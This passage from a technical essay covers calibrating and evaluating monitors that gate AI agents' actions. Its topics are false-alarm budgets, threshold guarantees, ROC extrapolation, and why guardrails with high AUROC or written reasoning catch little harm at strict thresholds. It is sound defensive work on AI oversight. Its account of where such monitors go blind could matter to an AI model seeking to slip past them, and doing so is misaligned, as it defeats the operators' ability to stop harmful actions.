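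The choice of unit also affects what counts as a detection. In the intrusion test, an alert counted if it came at any point during an attack, with about a minute's leeway. A gate has to be stricter and count only alarms raised on or before the harmful action. If an agent deletes a live database at step 12 and the signal rises at step 13, the task contains both an alarm and a harmful misprediction, but the alarm came too late to prevent the deletion.

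### Detectors that decide at different frequencies

Two detectors can have the same FPR and unit of time but differ greatly in how often they interrupt somebody. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared eleven detectors on recordings from a simulated chemical plant and a real liquid-sodium test loop. He altered the recordings to imitate attacks on sensors and controls, then measured how many of the altered readings each detector flagged at an FPR of 0.1%, which he had chosen before seeing any results. Both recordings have one reading every 30 seconds, so a detector that judges each reading makes 2,880 decisions a day. An FPR of 0.1% then means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

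Some of the detectors score a sliding window of readings instead of each reading. One of them, an LSTM (a neural network that forecasts the next readings), produced about one score for every twenty from a per-reading detector, or roughly 144 a day. At an FPR of 0.1%, it raises about one false alarm a week, and its FPR could rise to about 2% before it raised three false alarms a day. Blakely acknowledges this and describes his budget as a ceiling on the alarm rate, not a count of alarms.

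The comparison at 0.1% is therefore stricter for the LSTM than for most of the other detectors, at least for an operator who counts interruptions. On the real plant, the better of the two neural detectors flagged more than a tenth of the altered readings in only four of nine kinds of attack, while the best classical method flagged essentially all of them in seven. A threshold that allowed a false-alarm rate twenty times as high might close some of that gap for the LSTM. The LSTM's rate is also less certain because it is based on fewer independent scores.

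The number of false alarms could exceed three a day on new data, because Blakely set the thresholds on data the detectors had trained on. Successive readings also resemble each other, so three false alarms may well be a single episode lasting a minute and a half, which a control room would deal with once. The detection rates likewise count individual readings, so a detector that flags a tenth of the 120 readings in an hour-long attack gives the operator twelve chances to notice it.

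Some systems, at the other extreme, decide only once a day. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tests algorithms that monitor daily case counts of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. For such a system, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false alarm every three years.

Agent gates can differ in this way as well. Suppose one gate scores all 10,000 actions and another scores only the 1,000 that write, delete or pay. If the signal is low for all the others, which only read, both gates stop the same actions at any given threshold, and only the denominator of the FPR differs. At 1% FPR, however, the first raises about 100 false alarms a day and the second about 10, so the second looks far less intrusive. Comparing them at 100 false alarms a day removes this apparent difference. It also removes the effect of the easy file reads added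 to the ten-action example.

### Timeliness, top-*k* recall and risk-coverage curves

Several other plots are easy to mistake for an alarm-budget curve because they also set something desirable against a budget. One is the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which goes back to Fawcett and Provost's *Activity Monitoring* (1999) and plots time to detection against the false-positive rate, so lower is better. In a later talk, also titled *Activity Monitoring*, Provost (2001) gives the example of a fraudster who took over a phone account and made three calls within six minutes one night and two more the next night. An alarm after the third call could have prevented the last two, while an alarm after the fifth would have prevented none of the calls listed. Provost adds that several alarms on one case aren't equally valuable, and that false alarms should be counted per unit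 of time.

*A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* defines delay as the number of days from the start of an outbreak to the first alarm, and sets it to zero if a false alarm came before the outbreak. A system that raised an alarm every day would therefore have a delay of zero, and the problem would show only in its false-alarm rate, on the horizontal axis. Delay matters for monitors that watch a whole task go gradually wrong, but hardly at all for a gate that scores each action before it runs, since the gate's alarm comes either in time or never.

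Recall among the top *k* is the share of all harmful actions that appear among the *k* highest-scoring actions. The budget *k* counts true alarms as well as false ones, so *k* = 30 gives the earlier result of about 10 of 20 for C and 3 for A. A gate can't use this measure directly, because it must decide about each action before the next one, and the day's actions can't be ranked until the day is over. A gate with a fixed threshold that averages 30 alarms a day will raise about 20 to 40 on most days, and the range will be wider if alarms cluster. Recall among the top *k* suits tasks such as choosing which of yesterday's actions an auditor should read.

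Risk-coverage curves come from selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of actions the gate lets through, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. The budget is one minus the coverage, so it counts every stopped action, including harmful ones. At 99% coverage, each gate in the 10,000-action example stops 100 actions. Gate C lets about 8 harmful actions through, for a risk of 0.08%, compared with 0.14% for A, 0.19% for B and 0.20% with no gate.

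With harm this rare, nearly all the stopped actions are harmless, so an alarm budget is almost the same as a false-alarm budget. The two differ when errors are common. If a study counts every incorrect tool call as a positive and a third of the calls are incorrect, a gate could stop 30% of all calls with no false alarms. The risk axis also reflects both the detector's quality and the agent's. A risk of 0.08% could come from a good gate on this agent or from no gate on an agent that makes fewer than half as many harmful mistakes.

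Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, also depends on how common harm is. At an FPR of 1%, C raises about 112 alarms a day, 12 of them genuine, for a precision of 11%. If only 2 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, precision would be about 1%, and on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions it would be 98%. C's TPR and FPR are the same in all three cases. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore almost no guide to the alarms an operator will see. Precision on the operator's own workload does matter, because a reviewer who finds one genuine alarm in a hundred may start approving actions without reading them.

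### Where a budget comes from

The simplest limit on alarms is the time available to read them. An operator who spends two minutes on each alarm and has one hour a day can read thirty. Lack of trust can set a lower limit. Lippmann and colleagues thought that hundreds of false alarms per day would make an intrusion detector too expensive whatever its detection rate, and that analysts would not trust alerts they found hard to check. Neither limit shows whether reading the alarms is worthwhile. To judge that, the operator needs to know the cost of acting on a false alarm and the benefit of acting on a genuine one. A budget set at a round number such as 5% can be badly wrong.

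Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked this out for simulated robot arms. The arms were controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A monitor watched each attempt at a task, and when it raised an alarm, the robot stopped, reset and tried again. The positives here are failing attempts and the alarm unit is an attempt. Stopping a failing attempt early saves the time until it would have run out, which was always at step 220. Stopping a successful one wastes a reset and a fresh attempt. The gains and losses balance at a false-alarm rate of

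$$f^*=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{W}$$

where π is the share of attempts that fail, *d* the share of failures on which the monitor raises an alarm, *S* the saving per failure stopped, and *W* the cost of a false alarm.

For one of the two robot models, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor counted how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimetre. It raised an alarm on 88% of failures, on average at step 133, so each alarm saved 87 steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use one reset as the unit and assume that a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset. The saving *S* is then 0.09 resets. A false alarm adds 1 for the reset and about 0.30 for completing the task from a fresh start, less 0.06 for the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken, so *W* is 1.24. The formula gives a break-even rate of 1.0%.

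The monitor's threshold was chosen on validation data to give a 5% false-alarm rate. On new attempts the rate was 7.25%, and the monitor used 0.08 more resets per completed task than leaving the robot alone. This was partly because the threshold didn't transfer, but even a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would have been five times the monitor's break-even rate. A perfect detector that recognised every failure at step zero would break even at only about 3%, so no monitor, however accurate, could have justified the 5% target in this setting. For the other robot model, the monitor's break-even rate was 0.45% and its actual rate was 7.04%.

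AUROC measured over whole attempts was favourable for all fifteen combinations of monitor and test set, yet none was shown to beat doing nothing. It partly reflected how long attempts lasted. Every failure ran to step 220, so a score that only counted elapsed steps had an AUROC of 1.000. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 added almost no overhead, and less than the monitor did.

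Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost directly. In five of eight configurations, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on new attempts, which amounts to a budget of zero. A monitor gains nothing at the break-even rate and does harm above it, so a sensible budget is well below that rate.

These figures would be a poor guide for a gate in front of a delete command, because a failed attempt in the simulation broke nothing. The losses assigned to each outcome are also assumptions, although the monitor still produced a net loss when the researchers varied the value of time between 0.05 and 0.5 resets per attempt. In the simulation, a false alarm lost about fourteen times as much as a correct one saved. In the earlier example of 2 minutes per review and 400 per repair, a correct alarm saves two hundred times as much as a false one loses, and the acceptable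 FPR is correspondingly higher.

The alarm budget also depends on what each alarm triggers. When the same alarms triggered a scripted recovery movement instead of a full reset, the overhead was 3 to 13 times smaller, but the recovery movement was still not clearly better than leaving the robot alone.

The formula also gives a larger budget when the agent fails more often. With deliberately weakened robots, one monitor did beat doing nothing in three of six evaluations, and its largest gain came where 34% of attempts failed. If the first robot model failed half as often and nothing else changed, the break-even rate would drop from 1.0% to about 0.5%. If an operator upgrades to a better agent and keeps the old threshold, a gate that used to give a net benefit may no longer do so.

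## Estimating performance at low false-positive rates and locking a threshold

An operator who has chosen an alarm budget needs a threshold that keeps to it and an estimate of how much harm the gate will catch at that threshold. Both must come from a limited number of labelled actions, and under a strict budget the threshold depends on very few of them. With 200 harmless actions, the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the two with the highest scores. One more or one fewer strange, high-scoring harmless action in the sample would have changed the threshold.

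### Exact intervals for the two rates

The simplest case is a threshold that the operator fixed before he saw the data. Each of *n* harmless actions then either raises an alarm or doesn't, so the number of false alarms, *X*, follows a binomial distribution. The usual exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, contains every true rate that does not make the observed count *x* too surprising. Its two ends solve

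$$P(X\ge x\mid p_{\text{low}})=0.025\qquad P(X\le x\mid p_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

If the gate raises 2 false alarms on 200 harmless actions, the 95% interval for its true FPR runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. At a true FPR of 3.6%, the chance of seeing two or fewer false alarms would be about 2.5%, and at 0.12%, the chance of seeing two or more would also be about 2.5%. For an agent that takes 1,990 harmless actions a week, the interval corresponds to between 2 and 71 false alarms. Even if the gate raised no false alarms on the 200 actions, the 95% interval would extend to 1.8%.

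The same calculation works for the TPR, using harmful actions instead of harmless ones. If the gate catches 12 of 20 harmful actions, the interval runs from 36% to 81%. If it catches 60 of 100, the interval runs from 50% to 70%. Narrowing that to five points either side takes about 400 harmful actions.

### Too few harmless actions, or too few harmful ones

Usually the operator has no threshold yet and sets one from the harmless scores. With 200 of them and a 1% target, the four-step procedure for measuring TPR at a fixed FPR sets the threshold at the third-highest score. The true FPR at that threshold exceeds 1% about two times in three, and the middle 95% of its possible values run from 0.3% to 3.6%. For detector A, the invented detector with equal spreads, that range corresponds to true TPRs from 18% to 50%. Testing on a million harmful actions would measure the TPR at this threshold very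 precisely, but the FPR would still be unknown.

The effect of threshold uncertainty on TPR depends on the slope of the ROC curve. Detector C's harmful scores are widely spread, so its curve is flat in this region and its TPR varies only between 53% and 70%. With the same uncertainty, Detector B's TPR varies from 0.5% to 23% because its harmful scores are closely bunched.

Collecting more harmless actions fixes this problem but doesn't narrow the interval around 12 in 20, which narrows only with more harmful ones. Which kind of action is in short supply depends on where the data come from. An operator with 2,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful, collects enough harmless scores for most purposes within a week or two, but needs ten weeks to collect 100 harmful ones, and somebody has to recognise each of them. Benchmarks often have the opposite problem, because their designers concentrate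 on writing dangerous cases and add a modest number of harmless ones for contrast. Their detection rates then look precise, but the FPR reported with them is poorly estimated.

### An order-statistic rule

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and, in each one, picked the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the negatives raised an alarm. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the false-alarm rate over five subsets of the negatives, gave a true FPR above 5% about as often. Both methods set the estimated FPR at the budget with no margin for random error, so the true FPR is over the budget about as often as under it.

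The remedy is to aim lower, by an amount that can be worked out exactly. Take *n* harmless scores that played no part in training the detector, and lock the threshold at the *r*-th highest. Let α be the budget and *z*<sub>α</sub> the score that a share α of all harmless actions exceed. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold lies below *z*<sub>α</sub>, which happens when fewer than *r* of the *n* scores are above *z*<sub>α</sub>. Each score has a probability α of being above it. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the chance of breaking the budget is therefore a binomial sum:

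$$P\big(\mathrm{FPR}>\alpha\big)=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The operator picks an acceptable error probability δ, say 5%, and uses the largest *r* for which the sum is at most δ. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the detector works.

The strictest threshold available is the highest harmless score, *r* = 1, for which the sum is (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>. If even this is larger than δ, no threshold taken from the data will do. The minimum number of harmless scores is therefore

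$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With δ = 5%, this gives 59 for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the budget. (In the discussion of their own paper, Tong and colleagues swap two further examples. A 10% budget with δ = 5% needs 29 scores, and a 5% budget with δ = 10% needs 45.)

The minimum sample size gives a threshold that is probably much stricter than necessary. The *r*-th highest of *n* scores has a true FPR of *r*/(*n* + 1) on average. The values below are for a 1% budget and δ = 5%.

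| Harmless scores | Place of the threshold | Average true FPR | TPR of A at that FPR | TPR of C at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1st | 0.33% | 18% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 5th | 0.50% | 22% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 84th | 0.84% | 28% | 59% |
| Unlimited | | 1% | 30% | 61% |

Collecting 10,000 harmless scores instead of 299 raises detector A's detection rate by about half and detector C's by six percentage points, with no change to either detector.

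Tong and colleagues call the approach Neyman-Pearson classification, after the lemma about the best rule under a cap on false alarms. The lemma assumes that the two score distributions are known, and the order-statistic rule keeps part of its guarantee when only a sample is available. In their examples, the error being limited is usually missing a serious case, such as declaring a cancer patient healthy. An operator can likewise use the rule to limit a gate's misses instead of its false alarms. For 95% confidence that the gate catches at least 95% of harmful actions, the operator can set the threshold from the lowest harmful scores, which requires a sample of at least 59 harmful actions.

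### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a related method with a weaker promise and a smaller appetite for data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use it to decide whether a language model has memorised a text. They score *N* comparable texts that the model never trained on and give a new text with score *s* the value

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{comparison scores}\ge s\}}{N+1}$$

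They claim memorisation only if this value is at most α. For a gate, the comparison scores would be those of harmless actions, and the rule would set the threshold at the *K*-th highest score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down. If a new harmless action is another draw from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top *K* is at most α.

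That chance is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. The guarantee needs only 19 harmless scores for a 5% budget, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, about a third of what the order-statistic rule requires. But at those minimum sizes, the operator's threshold has a true FPR above the budget 37% of the time. An operator who recalibrates every week can reasonably accept this because the FPR averages out over many weeks, but one who locks a threshold for a year relies on a single sample and should want the order-statistic rule's stronger guarantee.

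Below the minimum, neither method can produce a threshold. Cooper and colleagues' test then never yields a claim, and in Gao's audit of activation monitors, a policy with too few calibration cases abstains. A gate that abstains has an FPR of zero because it never raises an alarm, so it looks excellent in a table that reports only FPR.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested such a guarantee on runs of a desktop-computer agent. Its Learn-then-Test procedure starts at a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, an exact binomial test checks whether a false-alarm rate above the budget is still plausible, and the procedure stops as soon as it is. With finely spaced thresholds, this gives much the same result as the order-statistic rule. The study randomly split 290 successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times, with δ = 5%. The test FPR exceeded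 budgets of 5%, 10% and 20% in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the repetitions. This is encouraging but only a rough check, because the repetitions reuse the same runs and a small test set can show an FPR above the budget when the true rate is below it.

### What breaks the guarantee

The binomial sum assumes that each score is an independent draw. Suppose an operator runs the agent 13 times on each of 23 harmless tasks, which makes 299 scores. If the attempts at each task all score about the same, the operator effectively has only 23 draws. The chance that none of them lies in the top 1% of harmless scores is 0.99²³, or 79%, so a threshold at the highest score has a 79% chance of breaking the 1% budget, compared with 5% for 299 independent draws. Real attempts at a task are less alike than this, so the true probability lies somewhere between 5% and 79% and has to be measured.

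Calibrating on each task's highest score avoids the problem but is slow. At twenty steps a task, 2,000 actions a week are only 100 tasks, so a 1% budget per task takes three weeks of logs and a 0.1% budget takes thirty. Gao notes that the high-confidence guarantee requires independence, not just exchangeability, which means that the order of the scores carries no information. The conformal average needs only exchangeability.

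The guarantee holds with tied scores as long as the gate stops only actions that score strictly above the threshold. If the code uses "≥" instead of ">", the gate can exceed the budget by any amount. Gao found this error in an earlier version of his own analysis, where it happened to change no result.

The guarantee covers new harmless actions only if they come from the same source as the old ones. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their agent's planner with a stronger model and left the monitor unchanged, the false-alarm rate tripled. The new runs were presumably better on the whole, but they differed from the weaker planner's runs, from which the monitor had learned what success looks like.

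An overshoot can also be bad luck, and the same theory can be used to calculate how likely that is. With the threshold at the *r*-th highest of *n* scores, the number of false alarms on *m* new harmless cases follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters *m*, *r* and *n* − *r* + 1. One of Gao's thresholds was the fifth-highest of 100 scores and had a 10% budget. It should have raised about four false alarms on 75 new harmless cases, but it raised 14. The chance of 14 or more is 0.17%, so the new cases almost certainly differed from the old ones. An operator can run the same check in the first week, because reviewers read every alarm and learn which were false. The detection rate can't be checked this way, because missed harm is discovered late or not at all.

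A δ of 5% applies to one locked threshold, so an operator who recalibrates weekly for a year should expect the true FPR to be over budget in two or three of those weeks. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator tries several detectors on the calibration scores and keeps the one whose threshold looks best.

Labelling errors are less dangerous for the false-alarm budget. A harmful action mislabelled as harmless tends to have a high score, which raises the threshold and reduces false alarms. But when the threshold is the highest of 299 scores, one such error can make the gate miss most of the harmful actions it would otherwise catch. The few top-scoring actions labelled harmless are therefore worth reading by hand before locking the threshold.

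### Extending the curve beyond the data

An evaluator with 300 harmless actions who wants the TPR at 0.1% FPR can expect fewer than one harmless score above the threshold. He can instead assume a shape for the score distributions, fit it to his data and estimate the TPR from the fit. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, use this approach to set the threshold itself. Their motivating example is a lung cancer dataset with only 31 cases of the class they want to protect, when a 5% budget would otherwise need 59. They assume that the measurements in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, which gives them a threshold that needs no minimum sample.

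The estimate then depends entirely on the assumption. The table gives three predictions of the TPR at 0.1% FPR for detectors A, B and C, generously supposing that the evaluator knows the AUROC and the TPRs at 1% and 10% FPR exactly.

| Detector | True TPR | Equal-spread normal curve with the right AUROC | Equal-spread normal curve through the TPR at 1% FPR | Logistic line through the TPRs at 1% and 10% FPR |
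|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 0.04% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| C | 46% | 10% | 31% | 40% |

The AUROC predicts 10% for all three and is right about A only because A has the assumed shape. Starting from the TPR at 1% FPR helps a good deal, but it still makes B look about twelve times better than it is and takes 15 points off C. The logistic line assumes that

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}=u+v\,\log\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

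It has two free parameters, so it can fit a steep curve like B's or a flat one like C's, and it does best overall. *Logit ROCs* (Staley, Bhatt and Stastny, 2026), a Redwood Research post that Gao cites, proposes that the ROC curves of AI monitors are straight lines on these axes. Gao chooses not to extrapolate.

All three detectors have smooth scores, which favors any fitted curve. Suppose instead that 0.5% of the harmless actions are of some odd type, such as a nightly job that always looks alarming, and score above every harmful action. With this addition, detector C has TPRs of 56% and 78% at 1% and 10% FPR, and the logistic line through those points predicts 32% at 0.1%. The true TPR there is zero, because the odd actions alone exceed the 0.1% budget, so any threshold that meets it is above every harmful action. A sample of 200 harmless actions has a 37% chance of containing no odd ones,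 and a normal curve fitted to such a sample would put the threshold for a 0.1% budget where the real FPR is about 0.6%. With 2,995 harmless actions, the order-statistic rule would almost certainly lock the threshold among the odd ones. The gate would then stay within its budget but catch no harmful actions, and the operator would find out why by looking at the highest-scoring harmless actions.

Even a mild error in the assumed shape can bias the estimated ROC curve at low FPRs. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) reports simulations with 300 cases in each class, in which a model used either the score or its logarithm. When the truth lay halfway between the two, the version with the logarithm tended to underestimate the ROC curve at low FPRs, and the version with the score tended to underestimate it at high FPRs. These results are averages over 1,000 repetitions,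 so the errors reflect bias rather than chance variation in a single sample.

Extrapolation is reasonable for planning, such as judging whether a signal justifies collecting 3,000 harmless tasks. It is a poor basis for a threshold that will protect a production database. At least for actions, the harmless data needed to set that threshold without extrapolating are among the easiest to get.

### Comparing two detectors fairly

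Two detectors usually run on the same test tasks, and some tasks are hard for both. Suppose there are 50 tasks with one harmful action each. Detector X catches 30 of the actions and detector Y catches 22, including 21 that X also catches. If an evaluator treated the results as coming from separate sets of tasks, the 16-point difference would have a 95% interval of about −3 to 35 points. Accounting for the overlap, with nine actions caught only by X and one only by Y, narrows the interval to about 4 to 28 points.

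The paired bootstrap does this without a formula, and it also works for partial AUROC and other measures.

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both detectors' TPRs on the drawn tasks and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

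The evaluator has to draw whole tasks, for the same reason that repeated attempts don't count as separate calibration scores. If he keeps the thresholds locked, the interval describes the two gates as they stand. If he also redraws the calibration tasks and resets both thresholds each time, the interval describes the two detectors and will usually be wider, because it includes the chance variation in setting the thresholds.

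The bootstrap can't show differences that the sample doesn't contain. At one budget, two of the monitors that Gao compares made identical decisions on all 38 positive cases, so every resample gave a difference of zero and the interval ran from zero to zero. The exact binomial interval is more sensible here because it allows for the monitors disagreeing on up to 9% of such cases.

The evaluator should choose the FPRs to compare before seeing any test scores, because even with two equally good detectors, one will happen to be ahead at some FPR. An evaluator without a set budget can use the 0.1%, 1% and 5% that *PSA* recommends, as long as the test set has enough harmless tasks to support all of them. Tong and colleagues show every budget at once by plotting a lower and an upper bound on the TPR for each FPR that the order-statistic rule can guarantee. In one simulation, two signals had the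 same average difference between the classes, but the positives were much more spread out for one of them. The bands showed that this signal was the better choice for budgets under 5%. Where the bands of two detectors overlap, the data don't show which is better.

A locked threshold seldom gives exactly the budgeted FPR, so a TPR means little without the FPR measured on the same test set. Suppose two teams test the same detector, A, with a 1% budget. One team's threshold has a true FPR of 0.5% and a TPR of 22%, and the other's has a true FPR of 2% and a TPR of 40%. If a table listed both results as "TPR at 1% FPR", the second team's detector would look much better. Kumar and colleagues report the realised FPR for each alarm they compare, and calibrate all of them by the same procedure. If the realised rates are far apart, the evaluator can also add a comparison at equal test FPRs, noting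 that no operator could have set it up in advance.

The realised rates must also come from counting alarms at the threshold in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which examines guardrails based on text similarity, found public code that instead estimated the FPR by linear interpolation between the two nearest thresholds stored with the ROC curve when the one in use was not stored. For a simple classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the code reported an FPR of 50%, but direct counting gave 23 false alarms in 1,500, or 1.5%. The classifier probably had so few distinct scores that 0.5 fell between a sensible threshold and one that flags everything. Counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations. For another classifier, the FPR moved only from 2.2% to 1.9%, and its AUROC stayed at 0.998.

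## Why a detector with a high AUROC can miss most harm at a strict threshold

A detection rate can be low just because the threshold is too high. *REALIS* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, includes a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 that catches only 12% of the generated images at the default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold it also flags fewer than 0.05% of the real images, so an operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of them can lower the threshold.

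The TPR at 1% FPR is measured at the lowest threshold the budget permits, so if it is low, the problem is how the detector ranks examples. A detector can rank nearly every pair of harmful and harmless examples correctly and still score a small share of harmless examples above most harmful ones. This can happen in several ways, each with a different fix.

The three score tables below are invented. Each has 1,000 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones, so a 1% budget allows ten false alarms. Within each band of scores, the harmful and harmless actions are in random order.

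### Harmless actions at the top

| Signal | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 170 | 10 |
| Below 0.3 | 800 | 0 |

This signal has an AUROC of 0.97, but twenty harmless actions score at the top, twice as many as the false-alarm budget allows. They might be nightly jobs that reset a test database. The threshold has to lie among their scores, so the gate catches about 5 of the 100 harmful actions. Another 80 score just below the threshold. If a better signal gave the nightly jobs scores near zero, the gate could lower its threshold to 0.6 and catch 90 harmful actions with ten false alarms. The AUROC would rise only from 0.97 to 0.99.

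Uncertainty signals are prone to this because they respond to things other than danger. The likelihood score, for example, adds a small amount for every token in a tool call. A harmless call with 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, scores 4.0. A short deletion scores only 0.7 if the model is sure of everything except the folder name, which it gives a probability of 0.5. Long harmless calls can therefore fill the top of the ranking.

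*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that the detectors' precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare the attacks were. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, with attacks making up 2% of cases, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. This implies an FPR of roughly 20%.

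### Errors made with full confidence

A detector can also fail to rank its highest-scoring cases because it gives nearly all its positive verdicts the same score. The table compares a detector with spread-out scores to one that scores every case either 1.00 or 0.00.

| Score | Spread-out: harmless | Spread-out: harmful | Extreme: harmless | Extreme: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 88 |
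| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 110 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | 880 | 15 | 940 | 12 |

The extreme detector looks better on the usual measures, with 93% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 against 88% for the spread-out detector, and an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.89. But when only ten false alarms are allowed, the spread-out detector catches 50 harmful actions and the extreme one catches none, because its 60 false alarms all tie at 1.00. Breaking the ties at random would let it catch about 15.

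*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) points out that the TPR at a fixed FPR depends only on the ranking of the scores, so stretching or squeezing them leaves it unchanged. Extreme scores therefore lower the TPR only when wrong verdicts score as high as right ones, or when rounding merges scores that used to differ.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model that checks text can give its verdict at once or reason in writing first. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, compared the two approaches at strict thresholds on two tasks. In safety detection, the model judges whether a user's prompt or a model's reply is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it judges whether an answer goes beyond the reference text it should rely on. A gate that asks a model for a verdict on a tool call would work in much the same way, although neither task involves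 predicting what an action will do.

The tests covered five ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1), and three models with extra training for one of the tasks. The data came from nine safety and six hallucination datasets, and the averages weight each dataset by its size.

Chegini and colleagues used the probability of the verdict word as the score. They wrote the start of the model's answer up to the verdict, read off the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, and scaled them to add up to 1. When reasoning was on, the model wrote its reasoning before this point. To turn reasoning off in models built to reason, they supplied an empty reasoning section.

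| Detector and task | Reasoning first | Accuracy | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | No | 76.9% | 0.884 | 40.0% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | Yes | 80.6% | 0.855 | 13.8% | 46.0% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | No | 71.9% | 0.843 | 46.5% | 59.0% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | Yes | 83.0% | 0.876 | 35.4% | 60.5% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | No | 81.4% | 0.889 | 51.8% | 65.6% |
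| QwQ-32B, hallucination | Yes | 85.8% | 0.921 | 39.2% | 69.1% |

In the safety task, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy but cut its recall at 1% FPR by almost two thirds. Accuracy was misleading because it was measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the reasoning model flagged 15.3% of the safe texts. AUROC also fell, but only by 0.03, which gives little indication of how much recall was lost.

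In hallucination detection, reasoning raised the AUROC of both Lynx-8B and QwQ-32B but lowered their recall at 1% FPR by 11 and 13 points, respectively. For each model, the ROC curves with and without reasoning cross at an FPR of a few per cent, and reasoning gives higher recall above that point.

Reasoning did help on questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its FPR on that collection was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so few confident false alarms pushed up the threshold needed to reach 1%.

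To see where the confidence came from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the verdict's probability at that point. For one safe prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over the safe or faithful cases that a model ended up flagging, the probability rose steadily along the reasoning and approached 100%, on both tasks and for several models.

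That average covers only cases that ended as false alarms, so it had to finish above 50% and doesn't show that reasoning creates more of them. Reasoning actually reduced their number. On the safety task, Llama-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others, which leaves 453. But at every FPR that Chegini and colleagues report for this model, from 1% to 15%, it caught less unsafe text with reasoning than without. An operator with a strict false-alarm budget has to raise the threshold, and this removes few of the false alarms that remain after reasoning because many of them score as high as correctly flagged unsafe texts.

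Na found no rise in confidence inside a similar safety model. A probe on the model's activations put the chance of harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Resampling the reasoning changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Both findings could be true if the model settles on a verdict early and the reasoning mostly raises the probability of the word that expresses it, while adding little information.

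Na also compared a small classifier with a reasoning model at 1% FPR and measured recall of 44.8% for the classifier and 10.1% for the reasoning model. This is weaker evidence than Chegini and colleagues' comparison, because the two detectors differ in design and pretraining as well as in reasoning, and Na built the one with higher recall.

A reasoning detector's scores can be extreme. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one that checks both text and images were zero or one. At 1% FPR, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Rounding may explain some of this, because Na ran the models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which any probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. If the scores were rounded this way, storing the log-odds of the verdict at higher precision would recover some of the lost ordering among them.

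### Stated confidence and averaging

Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and used that as the score. At 1% FPR, this score had zero recall on five of the nine safety collections without reasoning and on four with it. Its average recall was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% for the probability of the verdict word on the same prompts.

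Reasoning therefore helped stated confidence a little but hurt the verdict probability a lot. The two scores ranked cases similarly overall, with average rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Chegini and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the small number of distinct values, which causes the ties described earlier. A high overall correlation doesn't prevent this.

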